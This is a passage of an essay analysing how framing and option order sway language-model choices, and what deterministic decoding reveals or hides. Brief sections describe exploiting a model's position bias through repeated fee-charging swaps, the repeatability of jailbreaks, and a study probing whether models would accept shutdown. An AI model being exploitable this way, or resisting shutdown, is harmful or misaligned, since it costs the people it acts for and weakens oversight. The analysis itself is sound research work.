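The philosopher James Dreier tried to settle such cases by looking at the rest of the chooser's preferences. On his view, Maurice is rational if he really cares about the difference, which he can check by imagining a choice between mountaineering and staying home without the cowardice. Mamou replies that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. Filipović adds that Herb could easily pass it. Some language models might pass it too. When choosing between two identical portfolios, Ministral 3 picked the one in the same position 96% of the time, which looks like a preference for that position if only behavior counts.

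Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description containing everything the agent finds relevant, and that a separate theory has to say which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović doubts that any general theory can. If the agent's own interests determine which descriptions are legitimate, almost nothing is irrational, but if an outside standard does, rationality requires more than consistency. Filipović suggests accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not in others.

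When a model acts on someone's behalf, that person's interests determine which differences between options matter. If a model is choosing between portfolios for an investor, the order in which they are listed doesn't matter, because it doesn't change what the investor will own. This is true whether or not the model has its own preference about order. The standard is less clear when a model gives its own opinion, such as which of two jokes is funnier, but even then it is hard to see how being listed first could make a joke funnier.

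### When the wording is evidence

Description invariance requires a chooser to treat equivalent descriptions the same way. But logically equivalent descriptions may still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

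A chapter by the same two psychologists sets out the reasoning. "A fifth of patients die" and "four-fifths of patients survive" have the same consequences in logic. But what the patient knows is that the doctor said one of these sentences, and "the doctor mentioned deaths" is not equivalent to "the doctor mentioned survival". Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short argument from probability. Let $C$ be some fact that matters to the choice, and let $f$ and $g$ be the two frames available to the speaker. Then

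$$\text{if } P(f \mid C) > P(f \mid \text{not } C), \text{ then } P(C \mid f) > P(C \mid g).$$

Suppose a patient knows that 20% of people die after a treatment, but not whether that is high for treatments of its kind. Such a figure is high half the time. Doctors mention deaths in 70% of the cases where it is high and 40% of the cases where it isn't, and otherwise they mention survival. If the doctor mentions deaths, the probability that the figure is high is 0.35 / 0.55, or 64%. If the doctor mentions survival, it is 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. A sensible patient should be warier in the first case, even though "20% die" and "80% survive" describe the same result.

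Speakers do choose frames in this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported how often it landed on black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected.

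Listeners infer a cup's earlier state from how it is described. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. When asked for a half-empty cup, people more often chose the one that had started out full. Questionnaires indicated that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

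A speaker's choice of frame can also imply a recommendation. In another experiment, people read about a research team described as either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both versions. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its success rate rather than its failure rate. A manager who hears that a team "succeeded in 40% of its projects" therefore has some reason to think better of it than if told that 60% failed.

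This account works best for descriptions of a single quantity. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how it applies to ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. The newer explanation is that "75% lean" suggests the beef is leaner than usual, which is a good reason to rate it more highly.

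It is less clear that hints explain the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie told people how many would be saved and how many would die under both programs, asked which program they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording gives some evidence of which program the speaker prefers. But most people described the gamble in terms of both outcomes, whereas each version of the original problem mentions only lives saved or only deaths. Sher and McKenzie call their evidence preliminary and leave the question open.

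A language model learns from human writing, so it could plausibly have learned people's habits of interpreting wording. If a prompt describes a harbor view with sunsets and famous people's boats, a model may reasonably infer that the view is unusually good. If a user asks about a drug's "death rate", the model may infer that the user has heard something alarming. Changing its answer in such a case could be a sound response to evidence, even if the researcher meant the two prompts to be equivalent.

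A reversal caused by swapping the labels "A" and "B" is much harder to defend this way, because it is difficult to think of a reason a speaker would attach "A" to the better portfolio. Order can carry some information, since people often mention their favorite first and booking sites put recommended hotels at the top. A model that leaned slightly toward the first hotel might therefore be making a fair guess. But such a hint should matter most when the options are otherwise close, and Mistral 7B picked the first hotel almost every time, whatever the prices and reviews. A hint also can't excuse the investment choices in which Qwen 3 4B took money that would arrive years after a stated deadline, because no fact about the speaker could make the money arrive sooner.

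A researcher can test whether hints in the wording or order cause the reversals by putting both halves of the description in every prompt, such as "200 people will live and 400 will die", and stating that the order of the options is random. If the model had been drawing inferences from the frame or the order, it now has no reason to, and the reversals should stop. If they continue, such inferences don't explain them.

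### Frames that bring out different reasons

Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the chooser learns nothing from the frame. His leading example, from Greek tragedy, is Agamemnon, who can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He would rather fail his army than murder his daughter, but he would rather obey Artemis than fail his army. He knows that murdering his daughter and obeying Artemis are the same act. On Bermúdez's view, each description brings out real reasons that the other hides, and no neutral description includes them all, so Agamemnon may rationally value the act in both ways.

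Some formal theories allow preferences to reverse under rewording without inconsistency. Dietrich and List (2009) derive an agent's preferences from the reasons that motivate the agent and a rule for weighing combinations of reasons. If different reasons come to motivate the agent, the preferences can change while the rule stays the same. A frame that draws attention to loyalty or to murder could change which reasons motivate the agent.

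The obvious reply is that someone who knows both descriptions are true should consider both sets of reasons at once. If Agamemnon does this and still can't decide, he has an unresolved conflict rather than two settled preferences. Filipović's worry about Herb also applies here. If any reason that seems weighty under a description is good enough, very few framing effects will count as mistakes.

Even if Bermúdez is right about Agamemnon, his argument covers few of the reversals in language models. It applies only when the chooser knows that the two descriptions refer to the same thing and the framing brings out a consideration worth weighing. A model that receives each version in a separate prompt never has to reconcile them. The closest test would be to give it both descriptions together and explain that they are equivalent. An option's position in a list also isn't a consideration that someone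 could weigh against money or a human life. The argument is more plausible for moral questions, where "ending a pregnancy" and "ending a life" bring up reasons that people struggle to combine.

### Indifference and small improvements

If a model is indifferent between two hotels, either choice is permissible and it has to break the tie somehow, so most people would forgive it for choosing by the order in which they are listed. This defense fits part of the evidence, since the models in Buchanan and Foster's study reversed most often when two portfolios had about equal value according to the models' own fitted utilities.

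Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell indifference from other states. If someone is exactly indifferent between two options, even a slight improvement to one should make them prefer it. So a researcher can improve one option slightly and see whether the choice still depends on how the options are presented.

Suppose a booking model chooses between two hotels, the Harbor and the Station, which both cost $200 a night. It picks whichever comes first. The researcher then lowers the Harbor's price and asks again in both orders:

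| Price of the Harbor | Choice with the Harbor first | Choice with the Station first |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Harbor | Station |
| $195 | Harbor | Station |
| $180 | Harbor | Station |
| $165 | Harbor | Harbor |

The first row is consistent with indifference, but the second isn't. An indifferent model would take the Harbor in both orders once it was $5 cheaper. This model still picks the Station when the Station comes first, even when the Harbor is $20 cheaper.

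The table would look like this if the model gave a bonus worth $30 to whichever hotel came first. In general, let $v$ be the amount by which the model values the Harbor above the Station when their prices are equal, let $d$ be the discount on the Harbor, and let $b$ be the value of coming first. The choice reverses whenever

$$|v + d| < b$$

This is the earlier rule about the content gap and the position premium, expressed in dollars. Here $v$ is zero and $b$ is $30, so the order of the options determines the choice whenever the Harbor's price is between $170 and $230. For an indifferent model with no bonus, that range would shrink to a single price. Researchers can measure the range without access to the logits, so they can also run the test on commercial models.

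The estimates from the Hong Kong hotel study suggest that Llama 3.3 70B would probably not choose the second of two otherwise identical rooms even if it were HK$500 cheaper. The same discount should be more than enough to make Gemini 3.1 Pro choose it.

Buchanan and Foster's equation for Ministral 3 predicts that the model will sometimes choose the portfolio with the lower expected return even when the risk is the same. Suppose the first portfolio has an expected return of 10% and the second 11%. The extra percentage point adds only about 0.07 to the second portfolio's logit, while the first gets an average premium of 0.38. The second would therefore need a return of about 15.5% for the model to choose it. In the actual tests, when one portfolio was better in both risk and return, the model always chose it, but those improvements were much larger than the one in this example.

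A model that fails the test might also be defended on the grounds that its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may not prefer either, even if law paid an extra $500 a year. Many philosophers conclude that her preferences are incomplete. If so, she may permissibly choose either career, even with the extra $500.

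Incomplete preferences are reasonable to attribute to someone torn between law and music, but less convincing for two similar hotels with different prices. They also don't protect the model from losing money. Suppose the model has booked the Harbor at $195. A program offers to replace it with the Station at $200, listing the Station first, and the model accepts. The program then offers the Harbor at $200, listed first, and the model accepts again. It is back at the Harbor and pays $5 more. A person with incomplete preferences could avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse. A model that receives each offer in a fresh prompt can't remember what it gave up, and with deterministic inference it will lose $5 every time it receives the same two prompts.

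### When a reversal counts

"Small" has to mean small to the person the model is working for. Few guests would mind if their software ignored a difference of $1, so a bias worth $1 does no harm. The question for an engineer is whether presentation still decides when the difference is large enough to matter. A practical check has three steps:

1. Compare what the user would receive under the two prompts. If anything differs that could give the user a reason to choose differently, the prompts describe different decision problems.
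2. Put every relevant fact in both prompts, including both halves of any frame, and state that the order is random. If the reversal disappears, the model was probably responding to a hint.
3. Choose the smallest improvement that the user would care about, such as $10 a night. Give it to one option and ask again in both presentations, then give it to the other option instead and repeat.

If the improved option wins every time, the model was close enough to indifferent that the original reversal is harmless. If presentation still changes the choice after either improvement, the reversal counts against saying that the model prefers one option to the other. An engineer then can't predict its choice from the options alone, even when the difference between them matters to the user.

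Whether we can attribute a preference to a model depends on how much the options differ. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias is worth HK$150, we can still say it prefers a room that is better by HK$500, but we can't say it prefers one that is better by only HK$50. Almost none of the differences among Kireyev's 179 real hotels were large enough to outweigh the effect of position on Mistral 7B, so its bookings give us no reason to think it has any preference about hotels.

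## What determinism does show about preferences

Deterministic inference makes incoherence in a model's choices much easier to find, although it doesn't make those choices coherent. When the same prompt always gives the same output, one run is enough to show what the model chooses for that prompt. If the model chooses differently for a second prompt, sampling noise can't explain the difference.

### A test with two prompts

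Buchanan and Foster's equation predicts that, under greedy decoding, Ministral 3 will answer "A" in both orders for the portfolios with returns of 5% and 12%, so its choice of portfolio will reverse when the order does. On a deterministic server, a tester can find this reversal with one run of each prompt.

With sampling at a temperature of 1, the same equation implies that the model picks the safer portfolio 54.1% of the time when it comes first and 35.4% of the time when it comes second. One run of each prompt would yield different portfolios 51% of the time. But two runs of the first prompt would do so 50% of the time, so the tester can learn almost nothing from a single disagreement.

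The tester has to estimate both rates and compare them. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each prompt is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

which comes to about 107 here.

| What the tester wants to know | Total runs with sampling | Total runs with deterministic greedy decoding |
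|---|---|---|
| Does the order affect the choice? | about 214 | 2 |
| Is the safer portfolio the more probable answer when it comes first? | about 1,150 | 1 |

The second question takes so many runs because 54.1% is close to 50%. To test each of Buchanan and Foster's 180 trade-offs separately for an effect of order, a researcher would need 360 greedy runs or about 38,500 sampled ones. (With published weights, the researcher can skip both and read the logits.)

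Greedy decoding can miss changes in the model's probabilities, though. If a new wording lowered the probability of the safer portfolio from 90% to 60%, the greedy answer would stay the same, while repeated sampling would reveal the change. The tester also has to use greedy decoding rather than sampling with a fixed seed, because fixed-seed sampling can itself produce reversals.

Determinism also allows a comparison that psychologists can't quite make with people. Someone who answers both versions of the disease problem may remember the first while reading the second. A model can answer each version without the other in its context, using the same weights and arithmetic, so if a tester changes one word and the choice changes, the edit caused the change.

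If changing one word in a prompt reverses the model's choice, the word's meaning may not be the reason. Any edit shifts the later logits a little, and in long reasoning a tiny shift can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks early on, leading to a different conclusion. A tester can check this with edits that don't change the meaning, such as an extra space. If these reverse the choice about as often as the new word does, the word's meaning probably isn't responsible.

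### Replay, audit and exploitation

Suppose a customer complains that a company's model refused a refund. If the company kept the exact prompt, an auditor can run it again and confirm that the model gives that answer. The auditor can also change the customer's name and see whether the model still refuses, which can't be learned from a recording of the original run.

Determinism holds only for a fixed setup, so a company that wants its decisions to remain auditable must also keep the weights, the serving software and access to the same hardware.

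Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) write in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* that in many countries, a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may be guilty of deception or discrimination. Deterministic inference guarantees the same answer only if the whole prompts are identical, and two customers' prompts rarely are.

Exact prediction also helps people who want to take advantage of a model. Recall the booking model that gave a bonus worth $30 to whichever hotel came first. A dealer could keep offering to swap its current hotel for an equally good one, list the new hotel first, and charge a fee each time. Suppose each dollar is worth 0.04 logits to the model:

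| Fee per swap | Greedy decoding: does it accept? | Loss per offer | Sampling at T = 1: chance that it accepts | Average loss per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Always | $20 | 60% | $12 |
| $29 | Always | $29 | 51% | $15 |
| $40 | Never | $0 | 40% | $16 |

With greedy decoding, the dealer can find the highest acceptable fee by trial and error and charge just under $30 every time. If the model's weights are public, the dealer can test offers on a private copy and approach the real customer only once the scheme works. The same series of offers will work on every agent with the same model, setup and prompts.

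Sampling limits the model's losses in this example but doesn't prevent them. The dealer's most profitable fee is about $41, which brings in an average of $16 per offer. Sampling gives more protection against schemes that pay only if the model accepts several swaps in a row, as some money pumps do. At a fee of $20, a sampled model accepts three swaps in a row only 22% of the time, whereas a greedy one always does.

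*Stochastic CHAOS* similarly argues that determinism makes a jailbreak reliably repeatable once somebody finds it. Determinism also helps a company that discovers the dealer's scheme. The company can replay the scheme, change the model or the instructions, and check whether the fix works with one run per offer. Blocking those exact prompts would achieve little, since the dealer could reword them.

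### What a single answer hides

Greedy decoding returns the same answer whether the model gives it a probability of 51% or 99%. With two options, the logit gap is 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Almost any change in how the question is presented could reverse the first choice, but few would reverse the second.

When an answer takes more than one token, greedy decoding may not even return the model's more probable choice. Suppose a model can begin its reply in three ways:

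- "Harbor", with a probability of 40%
- "Station", with a probability of 30%
- "The", with a probability of 30%, always followed by "Station"

The model names the Station in 60% of samples. Greedy decoding compares only the first tokens, so it names the Harbor every time.

Repeated sampling can show how strongly a model favors an answer. Pinhanez and colleagues asked 26 open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and called a model "SURE" of a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. On a question with two options, a model that gives one answer 51% of the time would meet this standard in 2% of trials, while a model that gives it 99% of the time would nearly always do so.

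This turns out to be useful information. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B was right far more often when it was SURE:

| Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions on which the model was SURE | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 25% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 11% | 94% |

A deterministic model would necessarily be SURE of every question, so its accuracy when SURE would equal its overall accuracy, and the measure could no longer identify which answers deserve trust. Even with sampling, consistent answers can be wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, a small DeepSeek model was SURE and wrong on 33% of the questions.

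### What "The Hot Mess of AI" measures

The best-known recent measure of incoherence in language models also relies on variation between runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

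Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is total variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each. With sampling, it picks the right answer 70% of the time on the first question and 30% of the time on the second. The Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues used, is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

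| Decoding | Question | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | First | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Sampling | Second | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Greedy | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Second | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Switching from sampling to greedy decoding reduces the error-incoherence from 42% (0.84 / 2.00) to zero, although the total error is still 2 and the model's logits haven't changed.

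The measure's value for a deterministic model in the actual experiments would depend on what varied between the runs, which differed for each task. The last column assumes that every run uses greedy decoding or the same seed. If the runs use different seeds, sampling variance remains even on a deterministic server.

| Task | What varied between runs | Variance left for a deterministic model |
|---|---|---|
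| Science and general-knowledge questions | Ten random sets of example questions before the real one, with three samples for each set | Only the part due to the examples |
| Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down | Sampling alone, in 30 repeats of the same prompt | None |
| Repairing software | Sampling alone, in 30 attempts at the same task | None, if the tools and files also behave identically |
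| A toy optimization problem | 4,096 starting points, already with greedy decoding | All of it |

The first row is the most relevant to coherent choice. Changing the example questions alters the prompt but not the question being asked, so any variance this causes is a kind of sensitivity to presentation. But Hägele and colleagues report this variance together with the variance from sampling, and they don't describe varying the question's wording, the order of its options or its frame. Even a high score on their measure therefore isn't direct evidence of reversals.

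A score of zero could also mislead by suggesting that a model consistently pursues a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues associate errors from bias with such pursuit. But if a deterministic model answers each prompt only once, all of its errors count as bias, even if the model is a program that pursues no goal and chooses each answer using a hash of the prompt.

"The Hot Mess of AI" finds that variance accounts for a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. It concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Deterministic inference would make each accident repeatable, but it would not make accidents on new prompts easier to foresee.

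In one example, chosen for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected and switched between two options in almost every sample. Greedy decoding would have returned the same option every time, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a settled attitude.

### *Stochastic CHAOS* and the case for determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS*, the January 2026 paper that opposes deterministic inference as a default, distinguishes three kinds of stability:

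- Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt gives exactly the same output every time.
- Distributional reproducibility means that individual outputs may vary, but their probabilities stay the same across seeds, machines and batches.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same when someone repeats or slightly rewords the prompt.

Semantic stability is the closest of the three to description invariance, and a model can have either it or bitwise determinism without the other.

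The paper also claims that single deterministic runs understate how fragile a model is when someone rewords the prompt. The supporting experiment tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each task had an original set of questions and three altered sets: one paraphrased, one with small changes to words or grammar, and one rewritten to confuse the model. These changes were supposed to leave the right answer the same.

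Each model answered once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling, and the most common of the ten sampled answers counted as its final sampling answer. The "robustness ratio" is the average accuracy on the altered sets divided by the accuracy on the original set, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did not lower average accuracy.

| Model | Robustness ratio across the four tasks, one greedy answer | Vote of ten sampled answers |
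|---|---|---|
| Claude (version not given) | 0.79–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Phi-2 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.86–0.98 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.78–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |

These figures don't support the claim. Accuracy usually fell further with greedy decoding, so a tester who used it on the reworded questions would have seen more fragility. Testing only the original questions would have missed the fragility with either decoding method.

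The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the sampled answers were combined by voting. The size of the gap is puzzling too. If a model replies with a single letter, the most common letter in a large sample will be the one with the highest logit, which is also the greedy answer. Voting can do consistently better only when replies are longer, as in the Harbor and Station example.

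Other details also call for caution about the paper's numbers. Its captions label the values in two other tables as simulated and one figure as a placeholder. The paper lists a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a size Meta didn't release. For the commercial models, "deterministic" means only that the temperature was set to zero.

The paper has a stronger argument that needs no experiment. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability $q$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ samples is

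$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1% and 16 samples, this probability is about 15%, yet a greedy test of that prompt may find nothing wrong. Likewise for ordinary choices, a company that tests a booking model with greedy decoding and then deploys it with sampling hasn't tested the behavior its customers will get. If the company also deploys it with greedy decoding, that prompt still won't produce the rare answer, but another wording may.

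The arguments for determinism mostly concern research and training. When results vary anyway, engineers can dismiss a small discrepancy as noise and miss a real bug, a habit that Thinking Machines Lab calls defeatism. The company also tested remedies for the mismatch in arithmetic that can ruin reinforcement learning. Without a remedy, the reward collapsed partway through training. Using determinism to make the arithmetic match bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

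The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that engineers need strict determinism for regression tests, audits and some kinds of reinforcement learning. It uses its experiments to criticize greedy decoding, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's kernels make the arithmetic reproducible and are compatible with sampling. A researcher can run a prompt with 100 different seeds on a deterministic server, measure how the answers vary, and let anyone with the same setup reproduce all 100. For studying preferences, I think this is better than either a single greedy answer or samples that nobody can reproduce.

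### What determinism lets us infer

| What a tester sees in a deterministic model | What the tester may infer | What the tester may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time to one prompt | The model will give that answer again in the same setup | The model strongly favors that answer |
| Different options under two presentations, with greedy decoding | The presentation changed the choice | The model would also reverse its choice between other options |
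| The same option under two presentations | These two presentations lead to the same choice | Other presentations would too |
| A different choice after a change of one word | The edit caused the difference | The word's meaning caused it |
| No variance between repeated runs | Neither sampling nor the server adds noise | The model's choices fit one ranking or serve one goal |
| A series of trades that loses money | The same prompts will produce the same loss again | Sampling would prevent the loss |

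## How to get choices that survive rewording

Removing reversals requires changing the prompt, the model or how software combines the model's answers. Some changes guarantee that a particular difference in presentation can't affect the choice, while others only make a reversal less likely.

### Rewriting prompts into a standard form

Suppose a program $r$ turns every prompt into a standard text before the model receives it. For a hotel booking, the text might list the hotels alphabetically, one per line, with all prices in dollars. Let $F(x)$ be the output of a deterministic model for prompt $x$, and let $o(x, y)$ again be the option that output $y$ refers to in prompt $x$. The whole system then chooses

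$$C(x) = o\big(r(x), F(r(x))\big)$$

The original prompt affects the right-hand side only through $r(x)$. So if $r(x) = r(x')$, then $C(x) = C(x')$, however biased the model is. This guarantee requires determinism, because without it the model could give two different answers to the same standard text.

The proof also gives an upper limit on how often the system can reverse its choice. If the rewriter produces different texts for 5% of pairs of equivalent prompts, the system can reverse its choice on at most 5% of the pairs.

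Any remaining errors come from the rewriter. It may turn equivalent prompts into different texts, so the choice can still reverse, or it may turn different decision problems into the same text, which removes a difference that should have affected the choice. For example, a rewriter that replaced every prompt with "Choose A or B" would make the system consistent but useless, because the model would no longer receive a description of the options.

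Putting prompts into a standard form works well when the difference between them is arithmetic. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the odds as either a chance of success or the matching chance of failure. At temperature zero, changing the description changed the advice of seven models in 32% of cases. Nearly all changes were between a firm answer and "uncertain", and under 1% of cases switched between "yes" and "no".

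In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, reframing changed 34.2% of answers. Writing the probabilities in the same form reduced this to 6.7%. If the standardized prompts were identical, the remaining changes must have come from variation between runs, which a deterministic server would remove.

Free-form text usually needs a language model to rewrite it, and that model can also be sensitive to wording. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) describes a rewriter for reasoning questions in several languages, designed to improve accuracy rather than consistency. It corrected 402 wrong answers but made 110 correct answers wrong. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) recommends not rewriting short, clear questions, to avoid this. However, that weakens the guarantee, because the system may rewrite one version of a question and not another.

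A stricter approach has the model fill in a form and leaves the decision to ordinary code. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built such a system for medical guidelines. A model extracts a fixed list of values from the patient's record, then a program applies the guideline's rules to them. Two records that yield the same values therefore always lead to the same branch of the guideline. On one set of cases, the system with Qwen3-8B matched the reference answers 96% of the time, compared with 83% when the same model applied the guideline itself.

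The extraction step is the weak point. In English lung cancer records, the system with Qwen3-8B identified the exact stage in only 32% of cases. Its treatment plans scored 62.5 for agreement with the reference plans when Lu and colleagues supplied the correct stage, but 55.8 when the system had to work it out. If a reworded record led the model to extract a different value, the program could follow the wrong branch every time it ran on that record. The model also writes the final plan, so its choice can still vary where the guideline permits several treatments.

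### Sorting the options

The simplest rewriter puts the options in alphabetical order. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B after training both on 9,100 multiple-choice decisions, such as matching a customer's message to one of 20 banking topics. Shuffling the options could no longer change an answer, because the rewriter always restored the same order. But sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's, with no difference in accuracy.

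Sorting the options does not remove the model's preference for certain positions, and it makes that preference always benefit the same options. If hotels are sorted alphabetically, a booking model that favors the first one listed would favor hotels with names early in the alphabet.

Sorting the options alphabetically can still produce a cycle, because the advantage of being listed first may reverse close comparisons but not wider ones. For example, a model might slightly prefer the Harbor to the Abbey and the Station to the Harbor. With the options sorted, it may choose the Abbey over the Harbor and the Harbor over the Station, but still choose the Station over the Abbey. No ranking fits all three choices, even though the order in which the user lists the options doesn't affect them.

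### Averaging over orders

Software can cancel the premium by giving the model both orders and taking half the difference between the logit gaps, $G_1$ with the safer portfolio first and $G_2$ with the riskier one first. If the premium is $p_1$ in one prompt and $p_2$ in the other, and the content gap is $c$, then

$$\frac{G_1 - G_2}{2} = \frac{(p_1 + c) - (p_2 - c)}{2} = c + \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

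When the two premiums are equal, they cancel and only the content gap remains. Buchanan and Foster used this half-difference to measure preferences, and an engineer can also use it to make choices. In the Ministral 3 example, the software would pick the riskier portfolio, which the model favors on content, regardless of the order in which the user listed the two portfolios.

If the premiums differ, some bias remains in the result, but the choice still doesn't depend on the user's order because the software always computes both gaps. The method doubles the computation and needs access to the logits or good estimates of them. Comparing only the two written answers isn't enough, since a model that answers "A" both times has chosen each portfolio once.

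Averaging each option's score over all possible orders guarantees that the original order has no effect, because every starting list produces the same set of orders. This takes much more computation for longer lists, since $n$ options have $n!$ orders, or about 3.6 million for ten options.

A version that takes less compute uses only the $n$ rotations of the list, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option then appears once in every position, so any fixed bonus for a position cancels out. But an option's score may also depend on which options come before it, and the rotations of ABC don't include ACB. Even after this averaging, Teng and colleagues found that one shuffle changed 2.3% of Gemma's answers and 3.0% of Qwen's.

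Even exact averaging doesn't make pairwise choices transitive. The model computes the content gap for each pair from separate prompts, so the gaps need not add up. X may lead Y by 0.3 and Y may lead Z by 0.2, yet Z may lead X by 0.1. Buchanan and Foster had already corrected for position when they found cycles in Qwen 3 8B's choices, so those cycles were of this kind.

### Reading the options as a set

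The order of the options affects an ordinary language model in two ways. Every token has a position number, and the attention operation lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both. It gives all the options the same range of positions and changes the attention rule so that no option counts as earlier than another. One pass through the model then gives the same result for every order. These changes disrupt what the model learned in its original training, so it needs further training before it works well.

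A smaller design in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) processes each option separately, then compares the results in a final component that ignores order. With both designs, shuffling the list can't change the choice. However, the options still influence one another, so adding an irrelevant one may change which of the others is chosen.

Teng and colleagues removed that influence as well in a system called Prism-1. The model reads the situation and the question once. It then reads each option as if it were the only one, starting from the same position number every time, and no option's tokens can draw on another's. At the end of each option, the software compares the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to whether that option is correct:

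$$s = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

It then turns the scores into choice probabilities with the softmax formula.

Teng and colleagues also prove that a softmax over fixed scores is the only rule that gives every option a positive probability, ignores order, and obeys Luce's condition that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Let $v(a)$ be the odds of option $a$ against some fixed reference option. In a set containing $a$, $b$ and the reference option, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $v(a)/v(b)$, and by Luce's condition they are the same in every other set containing $a$ and $b$. So each option has a fixed score, $\ln v(a)$, and the probabilities are the softmax of these scores. Choosing the option with the highest score can't produce a cycle, because if $a$ scores higher than $b$ and $b$ scores higher than $c$, then $a$ scores higher than $c$.

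The table compares the methods on five sets of questions. Each cell gives the figure for Gemma 4 12B first, then the one for Qwen3-8B. For the middle column, Teng and colleagues tried up to ten irrelevant extra options per question and counted the questions on which at least one moved the answer to a different original option.

| Method | Answers changed by one shuffle | Questions on which an extra option redirected the choice | Accuracy |
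|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered list, with training on shuffled orders | 7.1%, 7.4% | 11.7%, 11.6% | 80.4%, 77.9% |
| The same, averaged over rotations | 2.3%, 3.0% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 81.0%, 77.9% |
| The same, with sorted options | 0%, 0% | 7.6%, 6.2% | 81.1%, 78.7% |
| Set-LLM, rebuilt for this test | 0%, 0% | 11.2%, 15.7% | 75.5%, 72.1% |
| Prism-1 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 79.5%, 78.0% |

Prism-1 takes little compute to run. On the banking questions it processed 221 tokens per question, compared with 282 for the lettered list. It needs training, however, and on a set of questions unlike those in the training data it was about four percentage points less accurate than the lettered list. It is also a poor fit for questions like "which is the odd one out?", because the model has to judge each option without seeing the others.

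The guarantee covers changes to the list of options but not changes to the wording. Each score depends on the text of the question and the option, so rephrasing either can change the score and reverse the choice.

### Training a model to be consistent

*Framing Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that telling a model to disregard the frame, having it reason step by step and directly adjusting its internal signals all give partial protection, or work only in some settings. Unlike training, these methods do not change the model's weights.

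Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general objective for such training:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ rewards good answers to individual prompts, and $\phi$ is 0 if the answers to two related prompts are consistent and -1 if they aren't. The number $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is needed because a model could satisfy the second term alone by giving every prompt the same empty reply.

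Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on portfolio choices with an objective of this type. Its main term pushed each logit gap toward the value implied by a chosen level of risk aversion, $\beta$. Other terms penalized particular kinds of incoherence:

| Prompts compared | Quantity that training pushed toward zero |
|---|---|
| The same two portfolios in both orders | $G_1 + G_2$, which is twice the position premium |
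| One prompt with two identical portfolios | The logit gap |
| Two portfolios, with and without a worse third one | The change in the gap between the original two |
| Three pairs made from portfolios X, Y and Z | $G_{XY} + G_{YZ} - G_{XZ}$ |

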